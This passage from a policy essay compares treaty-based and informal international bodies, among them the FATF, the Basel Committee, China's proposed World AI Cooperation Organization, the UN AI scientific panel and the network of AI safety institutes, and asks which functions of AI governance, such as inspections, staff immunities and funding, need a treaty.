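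One objection is therefore that both bodies get their influence from large markets and powerful governments. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard, which implied that foreign banks might have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee accepted a similar standard within a year. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American regulators wanted the standard partly to impose costs on American banks' Japanese competitors. The FATF also has much less influence over the United States than over small countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, though the country's other grades were good enough to keep it off the list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every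 company formed in the United States from it.

I don't think the objection shows that the standards were useless.

 

Investors can punish a country for missing a standard only if somebody has defined the standard and checked whether the country meets it. This kind of pressure also depends on the strongest states wanting others to change. An AI body that graded countries on how they supervise developers could put pressure on a country that needs foreign chips, cloud services or investment. It would have much less effect on the United States and China, which supply them.

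### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

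The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also lists Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States did not join, and the list includes no EU members. More governments signed within weeks, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it evidently considers the two treaties compatible.

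WAICO has a founding treaty, but the treaty appears to require little of members. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The most concrete account of the organisation's work comes from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly former Soviet states. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions inspections, binding decisions or penalties. If these accounts are a fair guide, members' main duties will be to take part and perhaps help fund the organisation, and the agreement's depth is close to zero.

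The agreement had probably not entered into force by early December 2026. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The one-sentence decision contains no reservation (NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 countries were now founding members. He said the organisation was still in preparation and would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, which has the same legal effect as ratification once Russia has notified China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

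None of the listed functions needs a treaty. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private association under Swiss law, published a standard for managing AI systems in 2023. A treaty does give WAICO legal standing, a permanent secretariat and some prestige, and it gives China, as host, a lasting central role in the organisation. Many members are probably attracted by access to Chinese technology and training, which can be reserved for members even when the benefits of safety cannot.

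WAICO's standards could still acquire legal effect through WTO rules, which generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. In 2012 the WTO's appeals body decided that the dolphin treaty's definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna did not qualify as such a standard, because countries could join that treaty only by invitation. Ma's promise that any willing government can join WAICO may therefore matter legally. If WAICO is open in practice, and other countries recognise its work on standards, a WTO member could challenge an AI regulation that departed from a WAICO standard. Such a challenge is some way off, and a WTO ruling against a large country would be hard to enforce now.

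### The UN panel and the safety institutes

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no treaty of its own. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by a resolution, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), which also set up a yearly intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on civilian AI. Their reports are supposed to be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot issue binding decisions, and no state or company has to give it information.

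Even so, the United States voted against the list of experts when the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. American officials objected to the UN taking any role in governing AI. As with the Paris summit statement, fear of breaching an obligation cannot explain the opposition.

The panel released a preliminary report at the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Its summary, the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), promises an assessment of the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) read the report as showing an urgent need for guardrails, citing its evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children. They work for a research and advocacy group that proposed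 such a panel in 2023, so they are not neutral about its value. The history of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggests that a purely advisory panel can have considerable influence. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988 without a treaty, and governments relied on its first report, published in 1990, when they negotiated the climate convention.

The network of national AI safety institutes has even less formal structure. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched it with the EU in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ, for example when a model is asked questions in different languages or works as an agent. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measurement and evaluation. The new name fits the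 network's work, but it also reflects the change in American policy, which a treaty might have slowed.

Joining the network gives an institute no right to examine developers' models. Each institute's access depends on its own country's law or on what developers agree to show it. The British institute has seen more than most because the leading companies have cooperated with it, but they could stop cooperating.

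| | Founding treaty | Binding decisions | What members must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | A few, under safeguards agreements | Little under the Statute; inspections under separate agreements |
| Basel Committee | No | No | Reviews of their banking rules, as a political commitment |
| FATF | No | No | Visits and public grading, as a political commitment |
| WAICO | Yes, probably not yet in force | None announced | No inspections announced |
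| UN scientific panel | No, a General Assembly resolution | No | Nothing |
| Institute network | No | No | Nothing |

### Which functions need a treaty

States have arranged compulsory inspection without a treaty, although it seems the most obvious candidate for a power that needs one. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, a pledge that came out of the Helsinki process, 35 states agreed to let each other inspect large military exercises and gave up the right to refuse. An inspection team could enter within 36 hours of a request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, before the two governments had signed the INF Treaty. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year.

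This worked because the inspectors visited soldiers and land under the government's control. Companies own most of the data centres that AI inspectors would want to enter, and a government that has made only a pledge needs a domestic law to force a company to admit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the same problem because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets American officials obtain a warrant if a company refuses entry. A legislature could pass a similar law to carry out a pledge, but it would have less reason to expose its companies to foreign inspectors if the other side could drop its promise without notice. A treaty that requires long notice of withdrawal is therefore a better basis for inspecting private AI facilities, though not strictly necessary.

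The immunities of international staff depend more on law. An inspector who brings home evidence of a violation needs protection from arrest and from lawsuits by the company involved, and courts normally require a treaty or statute to grant it. The Stockholm inspectors had diplomatic immunity for two-day visits, but protecting a permanent staff this way is harder. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki meetings, has no founding treaty, and its legal status and its employees' protection vary from country to country. Its members drafted a convention in 2007 to fix this but have never agreed to adopt it.

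Small bodies can avoid the difficulty by having a larger organization host them. The Basel Committee's secretariat is housed at the Bank for International Settlements, which governments founded by treaty in 1930, and the FATF's is housed at the OECD. The UN panel likewise relies on the UN Charter and the UN's existing immunities. An AI testing body could do the same, but it would have to accept its host's rules and politics.

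A treaty can also make an agency's funding more dependable. The IAEA's Statute lets its General Conference set each member's share of the budget, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. The OSCE also has a scale of contributions, but every participating state must agree on the budget, and from 2022 it went several years without one. Treaty obligations do not guarantee payment, as the UN's large arrears show, but if the treaty provides for a vote on the budget, a single member cannot block it. An agency that has to keep inspectors and laboratories ready for years would need more dependable funding than annual donations, especially if its largest donors were also the countries it inspected.

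Testing standards, peer review and scientific assessment need a much less formal legal basis. ISO, the FATF and the climate panel do this work without treaties of their own, and a treaty could slow some of it. The institutes can change a test as soon as a new model makes it obsolete, whereas changing a test written into a treaty might require ratification. As with other pledges, governments may also accept closer review when a bad grade does not put them in breach of the law.

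An informal group can help enforce a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporters of nuclear technology coordinate their rules, has no founding treaty, and its guidelines are not binding. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to most countries unless they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. This gave governments that wanted nuclear power a commercial reason to accept inspection. The countries that make AI chips and the machines for producing them could set a similar condition without waiting for a new agency, as long as they had inspectors whose findings they trusted. But in 2008, after strong American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its safeguards condition because the group's leading members wanted India as a partner, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT.
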